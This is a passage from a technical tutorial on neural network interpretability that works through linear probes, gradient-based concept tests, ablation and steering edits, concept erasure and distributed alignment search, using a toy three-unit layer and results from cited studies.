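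Park and colleagues deal with the problem by choosing an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Any claim about how similar two vectors are then depends on that choice. For some parts of a network, no fixed inner product works. Attention compares a "query" with a "key" by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Yao and colleagues point out that any invertible change to the queries, with a matching change to the keys, leaves the standard form of this product unchanged. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different cosines between their keys. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

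Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a single trained network are facts about that network, but say that anyone who wants a more general conclusion has to show that the angles are stable across training runs.

### Gradients at earlier layers

If more layers follow, the output difference is some nonlinear function D(h), and no single vector u describes how the network reads the activation. The nearest equivalent is the gradient g = ∇D(h), which one backward pass computes for each input. For a small step t,

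D(h + tw) ≈ D(h) + t(w·g).

The gradient varies between inputs because the later layers respond differently to each one. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero passes on a gradient only when its weighted sum is positive, so different inputs can have different active units. Attention weights also change with the input. Most language models rescale the activation just before the final linear layer, so g varies even at that point. If the model divides h by its overall size, making h longer has no effect, and g has no component along h.

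The gradient with respect to a unit can be zero even when the network uses that unit. Suppose the three-unit layer feeds a further unit r = max(0, h1 − 0.5), which is now the output. The four inputs in the first table of the running example have h1 = 1.5, −1, −0.5 and 1. The gradient is (1, 0, 0) for the first and last inputs and zero for the other two, where h1 is below 0.5. But raising h1 by 2 on the second input changes the output from 0 to 0.5. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore replaces the derivative with a step of finite size, which captures such nonlinear effects.

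Saturation has a similar effect. The gradient of a two-way probability p is p(1 − p)u, which is about 0.001u when p = 0.999. Taking the gradient of z_A − z_B instead avoids this at the output, but saturated units between the hidden activations and the output can still shrink the gradient.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a widely used test from w·g. To check whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they fit a linear classifier that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures and scale its vector w to length one. They then compute w·g for the "zebra" output on each zebra picture. The score is the fraction of these pictures for which w·g is positive. They typically repeat the fit 500 times with different random pictures and test whether the average score differs from 0.5.

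The score ignores the size of w·g. If the remaining layers are linear, g is the same for every input, so a cosine of 0.001 gives the top score of 1, just as 0.7 does. The vector (0, 0, 1) scores 0 because its product with u is never positive, and users of the test normally read a score near 0 as a negative influence. Reporting the values of w·g avoids both problems. *α-TCAV* (2026) adds that these values vary both because the inputs differ and because each new fit gives a different w. The two kinds of variation are worth recording separately.

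The sign can also be wrong. A step along (−1, 1, 2) lowers the output, although the group with the higher projections has the higher average output. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same kind of error in image classifiers, where vectors from support vector machines could produce arbitrary scores. For the concept "wing" in one network, noise in w made the overall sensitivity negative. The paper recommends activation patterns instead, which gave the correct sign because they describe how the groups differ. For the same reason, they can give weight to a unit that later layers don't read, as they do with h3.

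Averaging w·g over inputs can hide an effect. If the output is the absolute value of h1, the gradient is (1, 0, 0) for some inputs and (−1, 0, 0) for others, and the average may be zero. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, square the products first. For a single direction, their measure is the share

Σ(w·g)² / Σ‖g‖²,

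which averages 1/d for a random vector. They subtract the result for a probe trained on random word labels, after taking logarithms. Without that correction, the peak score was 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for probes trained on less data, while the corrected peak barely changed.

In the language model Pythia-1B, the corrected score was positive in 90% of layer and checkpoint combinations from training step 64 on. But Wang and colleagues warn against citing the score as evidence that the model uses a concept. Their g is the gradient of the training loss, which also depends on the correct next token. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own comparison of gradients with class means. Its gradients depend on the correct label, so the comparison can't show how the model normally produces its output.

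### How large a cosine has to be

The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between w and u is therefore more than five standard deviations above chance. But 0.2² is 0.04, so only 4% of the squared length of w lies along u, and a step along w has to be five times as long as a step along u to change the output by the same amount.

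Comparing with random vectors may make a cosine look more significant than it is, because activations and weights often concentrate in a few dimensions. The cosine between two unrelated vectors confined to the same 20 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.22, so a value of 0.2 would be unremarkable. Repeating the search with shuffled labels and comparing the resulting vectors with u gives a fairer baseline.

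A cosine near zero is hard to interpret too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality others had found between concepts appears practically everywhere, including places where it shouldn't. A small cosine can also accompany a large effect if the activations differ enough. For example, if the groups' average projections onto w are 40 apart, u has length one and the cosine is 0.036, then a step of 40 along w changes the output difference by 1.4 and multiplies the odds by about four. It is therefore useful to report both the cosine and the change in the output for a step as long as the gap between the groups.

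### Real separations that the output hardly reads

A low cosine with u does not make a separation false, as (0, 0, 1) shows in the three-unit layer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, reports a possible real case. Linear probes on the language model Qwen3-8B recovered the number of times a prompt mentioned a given kind of thing, such as cats, with an R² above 0.99 (1 would be perfect). Probes trained on shuffled counts had an R² of about −0.04. But when limited to the digits 1 to 9, the model gave the right count only 13.7% of the time.

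Garcia compared the probes' weights with the output vectors of number tokens. The absolute cosine averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at every layer, compared with 0.013 for random directions. As a positive control, Garcia trained a probe to predict the model's next token, and its cosine was 0.115. Retraining only the output vectors of the nine digits, which leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, raised accuracy on the nine-way choice to 60.7%. A linear output layer could therefore use the information in the activations, but the original one used it poorly. In free generation, where the model could produce any token, the retrained version still scored 0%.

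The cosines are weaker evidence than this retraining. In another of Garcia's experiments, training on counting examples raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.0074 to 0.0280, still below the 0.032 that Garcia describes as nearly orthogonal. Small trainable additions to the attention layers raised accuracy on the nine-way choice to 96.0%, while the average cosine at layer 2 stayed below 0.01. A direction in an early layer can affect the output without resembling any output vector, because the layers in between can transform it.

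Garcia also compares the probe with each digit's output vector, but the choice between two digits depends on the difference between their vectors. The output vectors have an average pairwise cosine of 0.735, so much of each cancels when one is subtracted from another. If two of them have equal length and this average cosine, and their cosines with w are 0.032 and −0.032, their difference has a cosine with w of about 0.09. The cosine with w also depends on how w is found. In the last few layers, it was 0.011 for ridge regression weights and 0.038, about three times the random baseline, for the difference of means.

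### Does linear reading force linear structure?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes succeed because of the transformer architecture. Attention uses linear maps to move content between positions, and the final layer computes its outputs with another linear map, W. They argue that any feature that passes through such a map must have a linear form that is the same in every context.

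Their argument has three steps:

1. They call a feature "communicable" if it occurs in more than one context and some weighted sum of the outputs Wh, with weights φ, depends only on the feature's value.
2. That weighted sum equals w·h, where w = Wᵀφ. Two contexts with the same value must therefore have the same projection onto w, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to it.
3. The part of the activation relevant to the feature then lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context. For a feature with two values, they conclude that this subspace is a single direction.

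The first step assumes that a linear function of the activation recovers the feature, which is most of what a successful probe shows. This step also doesn't require the network to use that function. If the columns of W are linearly independent, every vector w equals Wᵀφ for φ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w. Any vector that gives each group a constant projection in every context therefore meets the definition.

Suppose the three-unit layer has three outputs, equal to h1, h2 and h3, and the answer depends only on the sign of the first. The third output equals s, so s is communicable through (0, 0, 1), even though the answer doesn't depend on h3. The first output minus the second also equals s, so s is communicable through (1, −1, 0). The outputs therefore don't determine a single direction for the feature, even though it has two values.

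The argument does support the narrower claim that if a final linear layer predicts a label accurately, its weights give a vector that separates the groups. But the researcher can read that vector from the weights without a search, and a search may return a different one, such as (0, 1, 1) for the network's own answers in the three-unit layer.

Saurez and colleagues also test the activations for class names as directions. For example, they use the activation for the word "France" to classify descriptions of France that don't name it. In LLaMA3-8B, this method classified animals with 84% accuracy and countries with 83%. These figures come from the best attention head for each task, so they may be too high if the same examples were used to choose the head. They also don't measure whether the model's answers depend on these directions.

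Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. With other random seeds, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. Later layers can therefore use information that a search for a separating vector would largely miss. Saurez and colleagues limit their theorem accordingly, saying that it may not cover features that act through nonlinear gating, such as those that determine which positions attention reads.

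## Changing the activations along the vector

A gradient predicts how a very small step along w changes the output. To see what a larger change does, the researcher must run the network as far as the hidden layer, change the activation's component along w, run the later layers on the result, and compare the new output with the original. The network's weights stay the same.

### Four edits

In these formulas, μ is the average activation over both groups and h_B is the activation on some other input B.

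- **Removal:** h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w. The projection becomes zero.
- **Mean replacement:** h′ = h − (w·(h − μ) / w·w) w. The projection becomes the average projection.
- **Addition**, also called steering: h′ = h + βw. The projection changes by β(w·w), whatever it was before.
- **Exchange**, the interchange intervention along one vector: h′ = h + ((w·h_B − w·h) / w·w) w. The projection takes the value it has on input B.

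Removal and mean replacement are both ablations, but their effects can differ a lot. Suppose one group's projections are near 9 and the other's near 11. If w has length one, removal moves every activation by about 10, and mean replacement moves it by about 1. Removal's shift is five times the gap between the groups, so any change in the later layers may come from the shift rather than from the loss of the label. A later section describes how setting activations to zero can mislead even in a small digit network.

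Multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1 removes only part of the component. To remove several directions at once, the researcher stores orthonormal vectors that span them as the columns of a matrix V and computes h′ = h − VVᵀh. In a language model, the researcher also chooses a layer and a set of token positions to edit.

When adding βw to an activation, a natural unit of strength is the gap between the two groups' mean projections onto w. Setting β = (w·δ)/(w·w), where δ is the difference between the group means, shifts the activation's projection by exactly that gap.

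### What ablation removes in the three-unit layer

The three-unit layer has activations (s + n, n, s) and output h1 = s + n. The activations average zero over both groups together, so removing the component along the vector is the same edit here as replacing it with its mean. For w = (1, −1, 2), the dot product with the activations is 3s and w·w is 6, so the edit subtracts (s/2)(1, −1, 2) and the output becomes s/2 + n.

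| Vector removed | Edited activation | Output | Group signal left | Still h1 = h2 + h3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (s + n, n, 0) | s + n | all | no |
| (1, −1, 2) | (s/2 + n, s/2 + n, 0) | s/2 + n | half | yes |
| (2, −2, 1) | (s/3 + n, 2s/3 + n, 2s/3) | s/3 + n | a third | no |
| (1, 0, 1), the pattern | (n/2, n, −n/2) | n/2 | none | yes |

The top three vectors all separate the groups perfectly, but ablating each one has quite a different effect on the output. Ablating another perfect separator, (−1, 1, 2), even raises the signal to 7s/6. Ablating a separator of the form (a, −a, b) leaves a share 1 − a(a + b)/(2a² + b²) of the signal. This share never falls below about 32%, so some signal always remains after ablating a perfect separator. Ablating the pattern removes the whole signal, but also half of the noise.

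With noise of ±1, h3 is always +1 or −1 in the data, so none of these edited activations occur there. Removing (0, 0, 1) or (2, −2, 1) also breaks the relation h1 = h2 + h3, which holds for every real input.

Recording the output itself, such as z_A − z_B, is more informative than counting changed predictions, which would hide some of these differences. If ties count as half right, the network's accuracy is 75% before any edit. It stays at 75% when the researcher removes (0, 0, 1) and falls to 50% when they remove any one of the other three vectors, whether that leaves half of the signal or none.

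The result also depends on the units' scale. The rescaling described earlier doubles h1 and halves the weight that multiplies it. This changes the probe from (1, −1, 2) to (0.5, −1, 2), and removing the new probe leaves 86% of the signal instead of half.

### Reading along one vector and moving along another

These formulas measure the activation along w and also move it along w. A researcher can instead measure along w and move along the activation pattern a = Σw/(wᵀΣw):

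h′ = h − (w·(h − μ)) a.

In the three-unit layer, this gives (n, n, 0) and the output n for every perfect separator, whatever its scale, so it removes all of the signal and none of the noise. An exchange of this kind, h′ = h + (w·h_B − w·h)a, gives (s_B + n, n, s_B), the activation that an input from B's group would have with the original noise. An ordinary exchange along (1, −1, 2) with an input from the other group gives the output n, so it cancels the signal without reversing it.

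But if moving the activations along the pattern changes the output, that shows only that the network uses something that varies with the projection, not that it uses w. With w = (0, 0, 1), moving along the pattern changes h1 as well as h3, so the output changes even though it doesn't depend on h3.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced a widely used edit of this kind for erasing a label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes it as the affine edit that makes the label linearly unpredictable with the smallest expected squared change. The edit rescales the activations so that their covariance is the identity, removes one direction, and undoes the rescaling. For two groups, this is the formula above with w = Σ⁺δ, where Σ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the covariance, so the vector a points along the difference of means. If the labels are available when the edit is made, a simpler version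 subtracts from each activation what a regression on the label predicts. In the three-unit layer, both versions give (n, n, 0).

After this erasure the two groups have equal averages, so no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score may still rank the groups better than chance, as measured by AUROC. If there are fewer inputs than units, the training projections onto Σ⁺δ can take only two values, and the erasure may work much worse on new inputs.

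### Controls

Almost any large enough edit changes the output, so the effect of editing along w means little without comparisons.

One control for an edit is a change of the same size in a random direction. If the edit changes h by Δ, the control is h′ = h + ‖Δ‖r, where r is a random vector of length one. Removing the component along r is too weak a control because it usually changes the activation much less. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length on average, or about 0.02%, whereas the component along a separating vector might account for 5%.

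In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of control to test whether models trained on text and images use image-related directions to solve problems stated only in words. Their vector was the average text representation minus the average image representation. Removing it at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on following navigation instructions through a described space by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. In a test on the first eight layers, none of 101 random directions matched the vector's effect. In a separate comparison, removing the vector produced a gap of 15.2 points between the two tasks, while control directions that removed equally much of the activation produced a gap of −1.9 points.

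The researcher should repeat the edit with the difference of means, δ, in place of the learned vector w. If δ has a much larger effect, some of w's weights probably cancel noise. A δ computed from shuffled labels, or from groups that differ in an irrelevant way, is a stricter control than a random direction.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, added the principal component that best separated the languages to the activations, at strengths from zero to 30 times the gap between two languages' average projections onto it. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding five times the English–Chinese gap at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random vectors of the same length. In the late layers of a smaller Llama model, however, random vectors also changed the language to some extent.

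Srivastav reports that steering at the final layer makes the output collapse into repetition. But steering there at half the gap produced output that was 98.1% Chinese characters, with a repetition rate of only 0.036, so the collapse probably depends on the steering strength. A test at a single strength could have missed either result.

**Unrelated abilities.** An edit that damages everything will also damage the behaviour of interest. Zhang and colleagues removed half of a component in seven layers of BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. At this strength, the edit was not specific to spatial tasks. Accuracy on them fell 16.8 points further than accuracy on symbolic tasks, but accuracy also fell by 53.6 points on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and by 25.2 on a logic benchmark.

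The forum post *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a stricter protocol for a network with 599,296 weights that adds three-digit numbers. Probes recovered the carries almost perfectly, but a component counted as part of the mechanism only if patching it both ways between two problems changed the answer in the predicted direction and left the unrelated digits alone. The effect also had to repeat on held-out problems. Some components that had looked convincing failed the test.

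### Amnesic probing and its revision

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* showed that probes can recover properties that a network's task doesn't require. In response, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used iterative nullspace projection to remove linguistic properties from the last layer of BERT, then measured how much worse it became at predicting the right word. In the main test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

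One control was to remove the same number of random directions. Another was to give the erased labels back to the network as extra inputs and retrain the output layer. If accuracy then recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy when the word was visible, and reduced it by about one point when the word was hidden. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

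The other results were harder to interpret. To remove dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with methods that remove fewer dimensions. For each class, mean projection removes one direction, the class's average activation minus the average of all the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy after removing the property, and then after removing the same number of random directions.

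| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, original | 7.1% / 12.3% | 12.3% / 56.5% | 61.9% / 89.7% |
| Nullspace projection, repeated | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In the repeated version of the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection and LEACE did give such evidence, but the effects were much smaller, with the removal of dependency labels lowering accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Giving the labels back raised accuracy above 96% with both of these methods, but to only 74% for dependency labels with the original method.

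The random control is weaker than it looks for the gentler methods because it matches the number of directions but not the size of the change. 41 random directions in a 768-dimensional space usually contain less of the activation than 41 directions between class averages. In *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023), a similar random control left a small arithmetic model's accuracy at 100%, which shows only that the model tolerates losing random directions.

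*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) analyses a further problem, which can arise when a probe's label is partly predictable from a feature that the main task needs. In the confounded version of the three-unit layer, for example, h3 holds the prompt's length, which agrees with the topic on every training prompt. Someone who wants to erase length and searches for it by gradient descent gets (1, −1, 2). Removing this vector halves the topic signal in the output because the probe picked up the topic along with length. The output never depended on length, though the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses it.

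### Steering, and why the difference of means often works better

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compares the difference of means with the vector found by logistic regression as ways to separate true statements from false ones. The difference of means classified statements about as accurately, but adding it to the activations had a stronger effect on whether the model treated statements as true or false. Marks and Tegmark attribute this to a weakness of logistic regression. The vector it finds can tilt away from the direction that represents truth when the direction of another feature isn't perpendicular to that one.

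In the three-unit layer, adding δ = (2, 0, 2) to an activation from the group with s = −1 gives (1 + n, n, 1), a real activation from the other group, and raises the output by 2. Adding (1, −1, 2) also moves the projection onto (1, −1, 2) by the full gap, but raises the output by only 1. So δ steers better, even though it separates the groups less cleanly. It steers better largely because it includes every difference between the groups, including confounds, so a strong steering effect is weak evidence that the label names the right property.

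*MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated the steering experiment on a LLaMA-2 model and obtained effects of 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. An effect of 1 means that the edit changes the model's judgement as much as replacing false statements with true ones would, or true statements with false ones.

Interpretations of these vectors have become more cautious. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines how they change across layers. In early layers, they may reflect surface features, such as whether a sentence contains a negation, and they transfer poorly between tasks. At layer 12, which an earlier study had analysed, a direction that depends on negation and one that doesn't each explain about a third of the variance related to truth. In later layers, the vectors for different factual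 tasks become more alike. A result from one layer may therefore describe a temporary stage of the model's processing.

Steering can also work on average but fail on many examples. Braun added differences of means to the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours, using 250 pairs of examples to compute each vector and 500 to test it. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test examples. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

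Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. This makes sense because adding a vector applies the same change to every input, and no single vector can represent differences that point in different directions. Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem. Vectors trained on different prompts for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but their average effects were similar.

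Linear discriminant analysis separated the activations even for behaviours that Braun could hardly steer. This is to be expected, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the vector, and in a layer with 4,096 units, so few activations can be separated perfectly by chance. Separation along the difference of means is harder to produce by chance, and it did correlate with the reliability of steering.

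### Which parts of a probe affect the output

A probe's vector may combine components that the network uses with components that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of component in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They asked the model to judge whether statements were true or false, and instructed it to answer incorrectly. Their probe was a direction that distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

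They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here with 16,384 entries:

h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, and so w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

Each d_i is a fixed direction, called a feature, and f_i is how strongly it is present. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by |w·d_i|, their alignment with the probe, and separately by how much the gap between the outputs "True" and "False" changes with f_i. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then subtracted f_i d_i for chosen features and counted how often the answer changed.

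| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's projection | 17.6% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more than twice as much of the activation's length as removing the shared ones (13.9% against 5.7%), but changed about half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the difference in answers.

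In the paper's summary, removing shared features changes 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that matter only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The 27% is for 54 shared features. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, with 28 features in each set, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order is the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features is much smaller. Removing more features did not always change more answers. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lower-ranked features pushed the output in the opposite direction.

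The set of features that contributes most to the probe's projection did better than the set chosen by combining two rankings, which had the third highest rate in the table, even though its selection used no information about the output. That selection accounted for how strongly each feature was present, which |w·d_i| ignores. A feature can be closely aligned with w and still be absent from nearly every input. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust a probe's weights on their own, but not to dismiss the probe, since its full direction clearly affects the answers.

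In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features turned 86 of 710 "True" answers into "False" (12%), but only 4 of 90 "False" answers into "True" (4%). Subtracting a feature removes its average as well as its variation, so some of this difference may come from a constant push towards "False". Replacing each feature with its average instead would show how much. The check that the model still worked properly was narrow, since it mainly required the answer to be "True" or "False".

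### When ablation changes nothing

A network can use the label even when an ablation has no effect, most simply because the label may be stored redundantly. Suppose two units both equal s and the output is their sum. Removing either unit halves the output without changing any prediction, but removing both makes the output zero. A researcher who tests one unit at a time and counts changed predictions would conclude that the network uses neither. If a later layer divides the activation by its overall size, it can undo even the halving. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the same warning about amnesic probing, and adds that other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

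Later layers can also recover what an edit removed, for instance by copying it from another token. Srivastav replaced the language component of Qwen's activations with its mean while the model answered Chinese prompts. Doing this in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 89%, although steering in the middle layers could switch the output to English. The same ablation in the final layer, with no later layers to restore the component, reduced the share to 17.6%.

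Zhang and colleagues found signs of redundancy in Emu3, another model trained on text and images. Removing the image-related direction from either an early or a late group of layers caused very similar losses across tasks (r = 0.97). In BAGEL's layers for interpreting images, a probe on one such direction reached 73% accuracy, but removing the direction had no clear selective effect. Removing 16 directions lowered accuracy, but more on the symbolic tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7). The information may be spread over many directions that also serve other purposes. We can't tell whether it is spread out this way or absent just because removing one direction has no effect.

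The vector itself may also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues first estimated an image-related direction in Chameleon-30B from the embedding table or from artificial image tokens, and it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. When they estimated it from real images, the new vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one, and removing it produced a gap of 33.2 points between the two kinds of task.

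Ding and Zhang's null result for moving activations along a single direction has a similar limitation. With 80 questions, a change of 2.5 percentage points is two answers, so the test could easily miss a small effect. They also replaced the model's entire activation at layer 27 with the activation from a matching commonsense question, which corrected 24 of the 42 answers that the model had got wrong. Their control edits corrected far fewer, but an edit that gave each answer a random 50% chance of being right would correct about 21. The result would be more convincing with a count of the correct answers that the same edit makes wrong.

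Before reporting that the network doesn't use a label, a researcher should check that the edit has made the label undecodable at the edited layer and at later ones. Editing several layers and positions together also helps, as does reporting the smallest effect the test could have detected.

### When an effect does not show normal use

An ablation can also produce an effect through a part of the network that real inputs never activate. Suppose the three-unit layer feeds another unit, r = max(0, h1 − h2 − h3), and the output is h1 + r. On every real input h1 = h2 + h3, so r is zero and the output is h1, as before. Removing (0, 0, 1) sets h3 to zero, and r becomes max(0, s), which is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The output therefore changes for only one group, as if the network had been using h3 to tell the groups apart.

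Moving along the activation pattern avoids the problem here, because (n, n, 0) still satisfies h1 = h2 + h3 and r stays at zero. In a trained network, nobody knows all the relations that real activations satisfy, so the researcher can only look for signs that an edit has broken one. One sign is an edited activation that is unusually far from every real one. Another is an effect that appears only when the edit is several times the gap between the groups. Srivastav's strongest comparison uses edits of that size. A vector optimised directly for its effect on the output is especially likely to work by producing such unnatural activations.

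Exchanging components between matched inputs usually keeps the size of the change realistic, but it can produce an unrealistic combination of values. In the three-unit layer, exchanging h3 between two inputs from different groups gives h3 an ordinary value, but the activation no longer satisfies h1 = h2 + h3.

Changing activations along a vector may also affect predictions through something other than the label. Removing Ding and Zhang's direction cut the difference between the model's paired predictions by 96.3%, but erasing the label with LEACE cut it by only 21.6%. Ding and Zhang built the direction from the differences between the activations for a question and its reversed version, which differ in word order as well as in answer. Much of the 96.3% may therefore reflect word order, although LEACE may also have erased the label poorly if they fitted it to few examples. Measuring how well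 the label can still be decoded after each edit would help distinguish these explanations.

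## Searching for the vector by its effect on the output

The edits in the previous section test a vector already found. A researcher can also use such edits to search for a vector, with gradient descent adjusting it so that swapping components along it between inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. A vector found this way is chosen for its effect on the output, while a separating vector may have no effect. But gradient descent can also find a vector whose effect never occurs when the network runs normally.

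### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes it as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher states an algorithm that the network might follow and then looks for its variables in the activations. The steps are:

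1. State the hypothesis as a small algorithm with an intermediate variable.
2. Draw pairs of inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source. The algorithm's output is the target for that pair.
3. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions k for the variable, and start with k orthonormal vectors, stored as the columns of a matrix V. In practice, they come from a learned rotation of the whole layer.
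4. Run the network on both inputs and replace the base's component in this subspace with the source's: h′ = h + VVᵀ(h_source − h). For k = 1, this is the exchange along a single vector described earlier.
5. Run the later layers on h′ and compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target.
6. Pass the gradient back through the later layers to V, and update only V. The network's weights stay fixed.
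7. On new pairs, count how often the network's answer matches the target. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network that computes "x1 and x2" for inputs of 0 or 1 to show why the rotation matters. Its hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2, and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 is above 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), giving the base the source's value of x1 should change the output to "true". Replacing only the base's h1 with the source's gives a sum of 1.54, so the output stays "false". The projection of the hidden units onto (0.94, 0.34) equals x1, and replacing the base's projection with the source's gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

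Two later versions relax the choices in step 3. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes one that also learns the size of the subspace, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes one that allows any learnable invertible map in place of the rotation.

### Two early tests

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to answer "true" if two pairs of objects both matched or neither did. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, the search reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the best setting, compared with 0.60 for a search over groups of single units and about 0.50 for chance. Under the rival hypothesis that the layer stores the identity of the first object, accuracy never exceeded 0.55.

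In the other test, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word. The search found a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, such as "a taxi is a kind of car", again with an accuracy of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside that subspace for the identity of a single word and reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the subspace held the identities of the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network did no better than chance. A subspace, like a separating vector, can therefore be mislabeled, even when it passes the intervention test perfectly.

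These accuracies were measured on the training pairs and come from the best of three runs. This hardly matters for the equality network, where the rotation of 16 units has 120 free parameters and was trained on 640,000 pairs. For BERT, the rotation of 768 units has about 295,000 free parameters and was trained on only 10,000 to 24,000 pairs, so a perfect score on them is much weaker evidence.

### An effect through an unused direction

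*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the search can succeed for the wrong reason even when its result generalises to new inputs. The explanation uses two orthogonal unit vectors, a and b. The groups differ along a, but the later layers don't use the component along it, so the paper calls a "causally disconnected". The component along b is the same on every input, but changing it would change the output, so the paper calls b "dormant".

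Exchanging along a alone has no effect, because nothing reads a. Exchanging along b alone has no effect either, because the base and the source have the same component there. Now let

v = (a + b)/√2,

and let g be the difference between the source and the base along a. Their projections onto v differ by g/√2, so the exchange adds

(g/√2)v = (g/2)a + (g/2)b

to the activation. The part along a does nothing, but the part along b moves the activation to a place it never reaches on real inputs, and the output changes. Equal weights on a and b give the largest effect. If v = a cos α + b sin α, the movement along b is g cos α sin α, which is greatest at 45 degrees.

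Adding a fourth unit to the three-unit layer shows how strongly the search favors such a vector. The new unit, h4, is zero on every input. The next layer receives h1 and h4 separately, and the output is h1 + 2h4, which is still s + n on real inputs. Under the hypothesis, replacing the base's group signal s with the source's leaves the base's noise n unchanged, so the output should become s_source + n_base. The table uses a base with s = −1 and n = 0.5 and a source with s = +1 and n = −2, so the target is 1.5.

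| Exchange | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.5, 0.5, −1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Along h3 | (−0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Along h4 | (−0.5, 0.5, −1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Along (0, 0, 1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 1) | 1.5 |
| Along h1 | (−1, 0.5, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Along (1, −1, 0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, −1, 0) | 0.5 |
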